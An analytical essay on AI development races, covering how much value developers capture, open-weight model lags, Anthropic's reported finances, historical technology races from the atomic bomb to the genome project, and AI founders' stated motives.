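Cooper and Kagel's teams resemble a company's board more than a lone student does, but both teammates earned the same amount and had no shareholders or voters to answer to. They also had several matches to get over their fear. Companies that release new models every few months may have similar opportunities to learn, but two states racing for a decisive strategic advantage would race only once.

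## How much of AI's value a developer can keep for itself

Players in the laboratory experiments kept whatever they won, but an AI developer may not be able to. If rivals can copy its model within weeks, or competition forces its prices down to cost, users will get most of the benefit and winning the race will be worth much less to the developer.

Inventors usually keep very little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States kept about 2% of it between 1948 and 2001, and that consumers got most of the rest. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI was worth $97 billion to Americans in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. They based this on how much money people wanted in return for giving it up for a month. Four leading developers together had about $7 billion in US revenue from generative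 AI that year. That is about 7% of the two amounts combined, but Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return on investment, not all revenue.

Even 2% of AI's value could be worth racing for. Anthropic puts its potential market at $30 trillion. If AI created that much value each year, 2% would be $600 billion, nearly nine times Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue, annualized.

### What keeps rivals out

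A developer's simplest protection is to keep secret its model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It can also use its best model only for its own research, so that rivals can't even study the model's answers.

Computing power is excludable too, because nobody else can use a chip that a developer has reserved. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may also pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from their users, which a company with few users can't do.

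Customers may also find it hard to leave. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that a lead on benchmarks fades within months but that companies have built Anthropic's coding tool too deeply into their systems to replace it easily. The evidence for this is mixed. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's share prospectus, reports that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. This shows that they wanted more of the product, but not that they couldn't switch. About 83% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from usage charges, and a customer that pays by use can send its next request to a rival.

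Staff can also leave and take ideas with them. Karpf notes that Anthropic's competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries. If so, these engineers are getting a good part of the gains.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer get around secrecy without stealing the weights. American companies and security agencies accuse Chinese developers of relying on it. She Zongming's *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, disputes this. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, attributes Kimi K3's success to its original design. In October, after Anthropic had strengthened its defenses against distillation, Moonshot released a better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The defenses didn't stop Moonshot from improving, but it may still have used distillation, either with answers it already had or by finding a way around the defenses.

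### How long a lead lasts

One measure of excludability is how long a model that anyone can download (an open-weight model) takes to match the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4.

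Open-weight models seem to lag further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cites the October figure from Epoch AI, a research organization. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The online analysis *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. For overall capability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates from 2025 and 2026.

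| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall capability, best open model | 3 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
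| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The gap between public and private test scores suggests that open models do better on familiar questions than on new ones, so the true lag may be longer than three months. All these figures also leave out unreleased models, and as Raschka points out, closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Prices fall quickly once others can match a model. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 tracked the lowest price of a model that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a standard test. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of text) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Reasoning models got cheaper even faster. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-R1 rivaled OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 at one-thirtieth of the cost. Raschka put it only 130 days behind o1.

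Competition also limits what developers can charge for the newest models. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Kimi cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 on a capability index, compared with 58 for Opus. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same as Kimi. The developer of the best model can therefore still charge more than others, but less than it could without close rivals.

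### Who gets the money

Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how much a leading developer keeps. In September, Karpf described the company as having scraped together two profitable quarters in a row. The figures it has since published show only one quarter of operating profit:

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First quarter** | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | About −12% |
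| **Second quarter** | $11.6 billion | $974 million | 19% |
| **Third quarter** | $17.0 billion | −$567 million | 15% |

The first row is the half-year totals minus the second quarter. The adjusted margin excludes stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' charitable donations. By that measure, the company was profitable in both the second and third quarters. Without adjustments, it lost about $1.3 billion on $33 billion of revenue over the nine months.

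Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the cuts and discounts offset only about a tenth of the gain from extra usage. Computing power was a bigger problem, because Anthropic had to buy some of it on short-term contracts at much higher prices.

OpenAI also pays suppliers a large share of what it takes in. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Nearly half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft.

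Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors. Huxiu lists agreements worth about $114.5 billion with Google, which makes the rival Gemini models, and $110 billion with Amazon, which makes Ergo. Google would therefore earn something from Anthropic's success even if Gemini fell behind.

AI can be a good business despite these losses, because a developer can make money on its existing models and spend it all on the next ones. Tully (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic earned about $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter, up from less than a dollar in late 2025. Its capital spending in the first half of the year was only $482 million, because other companies paid for most of the equipment. But it has signed infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, and 70% of that amount is non-cancellable.

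### Why a short lead can be worth racing for

We might expect developers to race less if their leads don't last. But a short lead can make them hurry more.

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a month while nobody can match its best model and $2 billion a month once somebody can. It has just released a model and could finish the next one in three months or, working more carefully, in six. The new model would also earn at most $10 billion a month. If rivals need three months to catch up, the developer that takes six months earns the lower amount for three of them and loses $24 billion. If rivals need a year, the old model is still unmatched when the new one is ready, so the delay costs nothing over those six months. If rivals can copy a model at once, the developer never earns $10 billion a month and loses nothing by waiting.

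Developers with a lead of a few months are in the first position. The $24 billion is an avoided loss rather than a gain, in the terms used earlier for innovation races, because the developer is already making that money. Contracts it can't cancel add to the pressure, because it has to keep paying for computing even if its customers leave. Interconnects describes the market similarly, with the best closed models continuing to make more valuable tasks possible while open models reduce the cost of older tasks.

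Most of the gains may also be in the future. Tully puts Anthropic's expected value at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion when it sells shares to the public, which is at least 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who pay that much expect far larger profits later. But the company's revenue was growing by more than 1,000% a year, so they could expect those profits without believing that AI will take over its own development.

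### Whether a small lead will grow

Many people in AI expect that AI will eventually do most of the research on new AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads reaching that stage as Anthropic's core business plan, and adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. On this reading, Anthropic has both motives, since it hopes to gain from self-improving AI and fears that somebody else will have it first.

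The belief that a lead will grow can mean that the gap in capability will widen or that the rival will fall further behind in time. Suppose that one developer is three months ahead of another, and that each developer's research becomes ten times faster once its AI is good enough. The leader reaches this point first and, in the three months before its rival gets there, makes as much progress as would take 30 months at today's pace. The gap in capability is now ten times as large. But the rival then speeds up too and reaches the leader's current level three months later, so it is still only three months behind.

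The lag itself grows only if the leader has some advantage that its rival won't have when it reaches the same level. Suppose the rival has less computing power and its research becomes only five times faster. It then needs six months to make the leader's 30 months of progress, so the lag doubles. But if progress reaches a limit after those 30 months, the rival catches up completely.

There are good reasons to think the leader would have such an advantage. Revenue pays for computing power, and more users mean more feedback to train on. A developer that used its best model only for research would also keep rivals from distilling it, though it would give up the income from selling it.

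The lags have shown little sign of growing so far. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in 2026. Several other leading open models were two to six months behind. AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic's lead over its American rivals "could be fleeting", particularly as Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI.

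But the first version of the belief also predicts a steady lag, so these figures count only against the second. They are also weak evidence about a stage that may not have begun, or about models that companies keep to themselves. A developer could also have reason to race without being confident that leads will grow. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that a three-month lead will become permanent, that chance could be worth more to it than all the profit it expects from its current models.

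### Why some developers give their models away

Releasing an AI model's weights can be a way of trying to win, even though the developer gives up most of its ability to keep others from using the model. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) shows how. In the paper's model, each developer, whether a company or a country, wants to maximize its own progress minus that of its best competitor. Opening an AI model brings outside help, such as bug fixes and a better reputation among possible recruits, but competitors can also learn from it.

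Suppose three developers have made 100, 90 and 60 units of progress, and opening a model adds 5 to its owner's total. If the leader opens its model, the second developer learns enough from it to gain 8. The lead shrinks from 10 to 7, so the leader should keep its model closed. If the third developer opens its model, the leader learns little from it and gains only 1. The third developer's deficit shrinks from 40 to 36, so it should open its model.

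This fits the current market fairly well, since the best models are closed and many of the open ones come from companies that are behind. The rule has exceptions, though. For example, if the second developer gained only 4 from the leader's weights, the leader would do better to open them, even if the third gained 30, because the third would still be no threat.

Mladenovic and colleagues leave out money, which gives developers other reasons to open a model or to delay doing so. Amazon, which sells computing power, can earn money from customers who run a free model. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it released the weights. A company that is behind might also release a model to reduce the leader's profits, much as a firm losing a patent race may publish its research. Open weights are therefore weak evidence that a developer has no interest in gains it can keep.

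### Income and power

So far the prize has mostly been money, which is easy to divide. Users, suppliers, employees and shareholders can all have some of AI's value. Control is harder to share, because somebody has to make the final decision.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a share structure that separates income from control. The company's founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no right to income. A trust, which also has no right to income, can elect most of the board. Someone who bought a tenth of the ordinary shares would get roughly a tenth of what the company paid shareholders, but could not outvote the founders even with everyone else's support. Selling shares therefore spreads the income from winning much more widely than it spreads control of the technology.

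A lead can also be too short to bring much profit but long enough to give power over others. A three-month lead brings only three months of extra profit, but a state might need to use a military or cyber advantage only once. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a Chinese open-weight model had similarly strong abilities. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's maker, but their account is consistent with the lag of six to seven months that Barry reports.

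Five months is a short commercial monopoly, but a long time to be the only one who knows about thousands of weaknesses in other people's software. A government could have used those weaknesses for attack. It might still have been unable to dominate its rivals, who might have kept nuclear weapons or other means of retaliation that didn't depend on the software.

A model with open weights still gives more power to states with more chips. Two states can download the same model, but the one with ten times as many suitable chips can run about ten times as many copies. Cheap, widely available AI can therefore leave companies with thin profits while governments still have reason to fear a rival's lead.

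## What drove past technology races

In a few past races, either the fear of a rival or the prospect of keeping the gains weakened while the race was still going on. The United States learned in 1944 that Germany had no atomic bomb, and in 1961 that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles. In the late 1990s, the company Celera set out to sequence the human genome while a public project was giving the same information away, so Celera could keep its gains only briefly. These cases don't isolate the effect of either motive, because other things changed at the same time, but the people involved had far more at stake than the participants in the laboratory games.

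### The atomic bomb

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939, after German scientists split the uranium atom, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt to urge an American program. Roosevelt approved one in October 1941, and at its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of the country's annual output. Many of its scientists, especially Jewish refugees from Europe, joined because they thought they were racing Hitler.

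Germany had barely entered the race to build an atomic bomb. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, recounts that Germany considered an effort like the Manhattan Project but decided against it in June 1942. Its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and weapons factories needed the materials and workers that the project would have used. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also couldn't guarantee that a nuclear reaction wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Fear of a catastrophe that would hit everybody may therefore have helped keep Germany out, although the other two reasons were probably enough.

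An American intelligence mission called Alsos followed the advancing Allied armies to learn how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. In November 1944, its head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and "was not likely to have one in a reasonable time", as quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. Goudsmit later pointed out that this was eight months before the first American test, in a passage reprinted in the US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The Manhattan Project continued and tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August.

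One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, did leave Los Alamos. He had come from Britain and joined only to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he says that the whole purpose of his being there disappeared when it became clear, toward the end of 1944, that the Germans had given up on building one. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of spying, then conceded that it was worthless, but still insisted that he tell nobody why he was going. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so other scientists who had joined out of fear couldn't learn from his example.

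The first of the four tests is whether a developer slows down when its rival stops. The Manhattan Project as a whole did not, so it was not racing purely from fear of Germany. One explanation is momentum. When Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed, the most common answer was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but worried about their careers. Similarly, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leading physicists opposed building a hydrogen bomb in 1949, but Belfield notes that they kept working on the program after losing the argument.

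Continuing a project out of momentum can also be rational. Suppose a bomb costs 10 to build and the government has already spent 8. If the bomb is now worth only 3, the project wouldn't be worth starting, but it is worth finishing because the remaining cost is 2. A government can therefore continue for a benefit too small to have justified starting, so the decision to carry on in 1944 doesn't show that the fear in 1939 was a pretext.

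Ending the war with Japan was a benefit of this kind. Some of Rotblat's colleagues stayed on the Manhattan Project because they thought a bomb would end the war quickly and save many American lives. Japan had no serious nuclear program, so they weren't afraid of losing a race to it.

The desire for power after the war is harder to assess as a motive. Rotblat recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's director, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this some 40 years later and didn't vouch for the exact words. One general's remark also doesn't establish what Roosevelt wanted. Even if Groves meant it, he could have wanted American dominance or feared Soviet dominance. The war with Japan is enough to explain why the work continued until August 1945, but Groves's remark suggests that at least one powerful person would have wanted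 the bomb even without that war.

Belfield thinks that the scientists brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, since any government would have struggled to justify such spending in peacetime. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, with a great deal of help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. If Belfield is right, racing Germany after it had dropped out helped to start a real race with the Soviet Union. One reader objected that this judgment relies on hindsight, because the threat of a Nazi monopoly was bad enough to justify the project when nobody knew what Germany was doing. Belfield largely agrees about the early years. The objection is much weaker for the end of 1944, when the evidence showed that Germany had dropped out.

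### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In November, an official American study called the Gaither Report warned of a "missile gap". If the Soviets soon had hundreds of ICBMs, they might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, didn't join the pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect.

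American intelligence agencies revised their estimates of Soviet strength sharply downward:

| Estimate made in | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| **August 1958** | Could have 500 in 1961, or in 1962 at the latest |
| **1959 series** | 140–200 on launchers in mid-1961 |
| **June 1961** | 50–100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| **September 1961** | 10–25 launchers now |

The top row overstates the mistake. According to a footnote in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the agencies chose the number arbitrarily to illustrate how fast Soviet factories could work, not to predict how many missiles the Soviets would build. The second row, from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, is a real forecast, and it was about ten times too high. Even when they made that forecast, the agencies saw no sign of a crash program.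 Only the Air Force believed that the Soviets were aiming for decisive superiority.

By early September 1961, the agencies had new evidence, and a document published by the State Department calls the June figure "probably too high". Ellsberg remembered the true number of Soviet ICBMs as four, compared with about 40 American ones. The last row comes from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

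American building didn't slow down. Later that month, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, sent President John F. Kennedy a plan for the next six years. McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, compared his own recommendations with what the Navy and Air Force wanted:

| Missiles | 1961 | McNamara's plan for 1967 | The services' plan for 1967 |
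|---|---|---|---|
| **Minuteman (land-based)** | 0 | 1,000 | 2,600 |
| **Polaris (on submarines)** | 80 | 656 | 720 |
| **Atlas and Titan (land-based)** | 42 | 231 | 249 |
| **Total** | 122 | 1,887 | 3,569 |

McNamara's plan was about half the size of theirs but still multiplied the force by 15. The government kept to the plan's largest parts. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, McNamara (1967) reported 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris launchers, exactly the numbers he had proposed six years earlier.

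McNamara could still have been acting out of fear, even if the Soviets had few missiles at the time, because he was planning for the missiles they might have later. A Minuteman took about 26 months from order to deployment. On the Air Force's most pessimistic forecast, each side would have about 850 ICBMs in mid-1964, and McNamara wrote that the United States would not let itself be seriously outnumbered. In 1967, he defended planning for the "worst plausible case".

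But McNamara had also told Kennedy that if the Soviets built more than expected, the United States would find out in time to respond, and he was expanding Minuteman production to more than 60 a month so that it could. That gave him less reason to order so many missiles in advance. The September 1961 forecast of 75–125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963 was also about right. A later estimate published by the State Department put the number operational in October 1963 at 105–120. McNamara's plan called for 363 American ICBMs by mid-1963, about three times as many.

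The US military services' requests suggest that some people stood to gain from the missile buildup. For the 1963 budget, the Air Force asked for 600 Minutemen in fixed silos, while the Army and Navy favored at most 100. The Navy asked for 160 Polaris missiles, and the Air Force recommended none. Fear of the Soviet Union can't explain why the Air Force and Navy each wanted so much more of its own missile than the other did, since both faced the same enemy. But officers may sincerely believe in the weapons they know best.

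Politicians also had a stake in the missile gap. Democrats had accused the Republicans of allowing it, and the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* notes that Kennedy then narrowly won the 1960 election and supported the Minuteman program. Early in Kennedy's presidency, McNamara told reporters that the Soviets probably had no more ICBMs than the United States. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* describes the resulting uproar, which soon reached the White House. Belfield says it is still unclear whether Kennedy believed in the gap or just found it useful.

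Ellsberg concluded from the new estimate that the Soviets couldn't be bent on conquest the way Hitler had been, because they could have built many more missiles in the only years when a surprise attack might have worked, and had chosen not to. He was treating their restraint as a signal that an aggressive state would not have sent. But the intelligence agencies thought the Soviets were waiting for a better ICBM, because their first was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, and still wanted several hundred. Waiting for better technology would have looked much like losing interest. The Soviets also had 250–300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe.

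Correcting the mistake in public may have frightened the Soviets. On October 21, 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, gave a speech revealing that the United States knew there was no gap. Four days earlier, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and Belfield says the Soviets took the speech as a deliberate humiliation. Nine days after the speech, they tested the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded. They must have started preparing a test of that size before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech can't be the whole explanation. Belfield suggests the speech may also have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later.

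### How often fear rests on a mistake

Belfield also cites the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s. American agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built its own fleet up to more than 2,500. The Soviets made only 93 of the bomber in question, and it couldn't reach the continental United States.

Biological weapons are a closer test of what happens when a rival stops. President Richard Nixon announced the end of the American program in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons but assumed that the Americans would cheat, and it secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Belfield adds that the Soviet program had created officials and institutions with an interest in its growth. Nixon's decision shows that a government can end a weapons program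 before its rival does.

These cases don't establish that most fears are exaggerated. A reader complained that Belfield had chosen two examples that fit the argument and passed quickly over those that didn't, such as the Soviet atomic bomb, which took four years when the United States had expected a decade. Belfield replied that the essay was a cautionary tale, not a count of how often each mistake occurs. A related article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) says that some crash programs are justified but recommends gathering intelligence first.

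Secrecy made the mistakes last longer. Rotblat couldn't explain his resignation. The government classified the 1961 estimate above top secret, so few of the people working to close the missile gap could learn that it didn't exist. Secrecy can also keep an AI developer's staff working out of fear of a rival after its leaders have stopped being afraid.

### The human genome

The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read all of human DNA, began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In 1996, the heads of its largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. In 1998, Celera, a new company led by Craig Venter, announced that it would sequence the whole genome in three years. The public project then moved its deadline up to 2003 and promised a rough draft before that. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing,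 and the public project finished in April 2003.

Celera could sell only what the public project hadn't yet released. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, counts 1,682 genes still unreleased by the project after the 2001 drafts, about 6% of those now known. Academics could use Celera's data for free in noncommercial research, but selling a product based on it required a license. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though they knew all of it would be free by 2003. Venter said they "didn't want to wait for it".

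The prospect of free data didn't deter Celera, which entered the race two years after the Bermuda agreement. That prospect probably made Celera hurry, because it could no longer sell any gene that the public project posted first. AI companies with a lead of a few months are in a similar position.

Celera's decision to stop in 2001 is better evidence that the motive to race for gains depends on being able to keep them. The company left the rest of the work to a competitor that had nothing to sell, and eventually became a healthcare business. However, Celera had promised a genome in three years and had more or less delivered one, so it might have stopped anyway. It had applied for patents on many genes, and although most of the applications failed, in 1998 it may have expected to own its discoveries for much longer than two years.

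Celera was racing for gains it could keep, but the public project hurried to stop anyone from owning the genome. It had wanted a near-perfect sequence, but after Celera appeared it released a rougher draft so that most of the genome would be in the public domain as soon as possible. Its scientists surely wanted credit for being first as well, but the project gave away its results and sped up when a company threatened to own them, as the fear motive predicts.

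Celera's restrictions held back later research. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories used 3% of Celera's genes in diagnostic tests and 5.4% of the others. But part of this difference arose because the public project had sequenced genes of known medical value first, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, which left Celera with less promising ones.

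Williams therefore also tracked the same genes before and after the restrictions on them ended. She compared Celera genes that the public project resequenced in 2002 with those it resequenced in 2003. The two groups had looked equally promising before that. Williams concludes that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20–30%. Genes that Celera controlled for an extra year still seemed to be about a year behind at the end of the decade.

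Williams doesn't judge whether the race was worth it overall. Many observers thought Celera's entry made the public project speed up. If it moved the genome's completion from 2005 to 2003, every gene became available sooner, while the restrictions affected only 6% of them. In that case, the race for a prize the winner could keep might have done more good than the restrictions did harm.

### Protein structures and scientific credit

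Academic scientists race mostly for credit. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and two teams sometimes work on the same protein without knowing how far along the other is. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, find that teams that lose such a race receive 21% fewer citations and are less likely to publish in a top journal. In a 2023 draft, they stress that the winner doesn't get all the credit. The winner also gains no power over the loser, so this is close to a race for gain alone.

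In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) model how racing affects the quality of research on protein structures. A team that spends longer on a protein gets a better structure but is more likely to lose the race. The most important proteins attract the most teams, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work most.

They tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures with scores for how well each one fits the experimental data. They measured a protein's potential by predicting how often others would cite its structure, based on facts available before the project began, such as how many papers already discussed the protein. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, and the quality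 of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein tested whether quality was lower for important proteins because those proteins are harder to work on. Controlling for complexity made little difference. They also looked at government-funded groups whose job is to fill gaps in the collection of known protein structures. These groups publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists, so they have less reason to fear being beaten. The quality of their work dropped much less for important proteins. In a separate survey experiment, scientists from several fields said they would work faster and run fewer checks if they thought a project was very competitive.

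Later teams made up most of the lost quality, usually by doing a new experiment, which typically costs $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The scientists therefore cut corners for a fairly modest prize, without an enemy to fear. If AI companies behave similarly, relieving their fear of each other wouldn't be enough to make them careful.

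### Disk drives and who innovates most

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied a commercial race among disk drive manufacturers between 1971 and 1988. Progress in this industry is easy to measure by how much data a drive can store in a given area. Lerner found that companies behind the leader were more likely to innovate than the leader was. Over the industry's longer history, companies just behind the leader were also the most likely to advance the following year, and those further behind survived longer than one would expect if the winner took everything.

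This pattern counts against the idea that a small head start makes everyone else give up, at least in an industry where laggards can leapfrog the leader. It also fits Arrow's replacement effect, but leaders might equally have eased off because they saw no serious threat. We therefore can't tell from the pattern whether the leaders were greedy or afraid.

A company can also lead a technical race and still lose its market. Large companies tended to do well technically but, over time, became weaker competitors than small ones.

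### What the cases share and how AI differs

In the two nuclear cases, the original fear disappeared and the work continued, while Celera stopped sequencing when there was little left to sell. The nuclear cases suggest that a race can continue for reasons other than the one that started it. Comparing them with Celera doesn't show that shrinking the prize works better than removing the fear, because the nuclear planners had other enemies and future threats to worry about, and Celera had roughly finished what it set out to do. Belfield thinks that stopping a crash program is probably harder than not beginning one. If so, good information about a rival is most useful before the money and staff are in place.

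Unlike the atomic bomb and the missile, AI earns money while it is being developed. Companies sell each new model while they work on the next, so they would still have customers to win if the fear of a rival vanished. In 2022, Belfield worried that fear of China might drive the United States to spend 0.4% of its output, or about $84 billion a year, on a crash program to build AGI. Anthropic alone has since committed to spending about $895 billion, according to Nolan's report on its accounts. That is more than ten times as much, though it is a total rather than a yearly figure, and Anthropic has customers as well as rivals to consider.

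AI developers know more about each other than the Manhattan Project's scientists knew about Germany, because anyone can test a model once it is on sale. They know much less about rivals' unreleased models. Analysts could settle the argument over how many missiles the Soviet Union had by finding and counting launch sites, but they can't tell what a model can do from a photograph of a data center.

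In most of these races, the winner could also expect to keep control of the prize. A Minuteman missile could start a war, but it had no aims of its own, and a badly made protein structure costs $120,000 to redo. Grace compares AI developers to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether it contains treasure or enemy agents. A developer that rushes to build AI before its rival might lose control of the system it was counting on for protection.

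## What AI developers and governments say and do

Most of the record on AI is public statements by people who have reason to make their motives look good. Historians can compare what American officials said about Soviet missiles with what the intelligence agencies were telling them in secret, but little evidence of that kind exists yet for AI.

### How much a statement is worth

Fear of a worse rival is a more respectable reason for racing than profit. A chief executive sounds more responsible telling Congress that the company must hurry because China is close behind than because of next year's revenue. Companies therefore have reason to talk about fear in public, whichever motive they have, and to talk to investors about the gains they expect. Anthropic has told investors that its market is worth $30 trillion and told the public that AI should advance more slowly, and it may believe both.

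Private remarks are better evidence of motive than public statements, especially if the speaker didn't expect anyone to read them out in court. Actions that require a sacrifice are better still, if a company with the other motive wouldn't take them. A company gives up a lot by postponing a model that would have won thousands of customers, but nothing if the model wasn't ready. Outsiders usually can't tell whether it was ready.

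### What the founders were afraid of

OpenAI's founders discussed their motives in emails that became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Each side had reason to publish emails that helped its case. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. He suggested a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world while paying its staff like a startup. In early 2016, Musk argued for higher salary offers. He told his colleagues that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him extreme mental stress, and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won.

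By 2017 OpenAI's founders also feared each other. They had decided they needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power, and Musk wanted to control that company. That September, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote in an email that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They also asked Altman why the CEO title mattered so much to him.

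These emails are good evidence that fear of domination can drive a company as well as a state. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, and its founders were arguing about who would control AGI. But it is hard to tell whether someone wants to take charge to prevent a dictatorship or simply wants to be in charge, and Sutskever and Brockman were unsure about Musk and Altman after working with them for nearly two years. The founders had also meant to share the benefits of AGI, but they moved away from a pure nonprofit partly because they thought it would leave them with too little money to compete with Google. Their fear of a rival therefore gave them a reason to seek profits.

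Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021. In his November essay, Amodei says they hoped to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. They planned to build AI carefully, publish their safety methods and pressure other companies to match them. For example, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. The argument depends on the assumption that others will build powerful AI anyway.

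Amodei adds that this "Race to the Top" works better for the leading company, though being ahead also accelerates the field. Revenue and a lead therefore help both Anthropic's mission and its shareholders, so we can't tell from its commercial success which it cares about more. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as a reason not to race for first place, since Anthropic's speed leads other companies to speed up too.

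The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all said they were worried about what existing developers would do. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's wanted a more careful company than OpenAI, and Musk started xAI in 2023 after falling out with OpenAI. Each new company gave the others one more rival to worry about.

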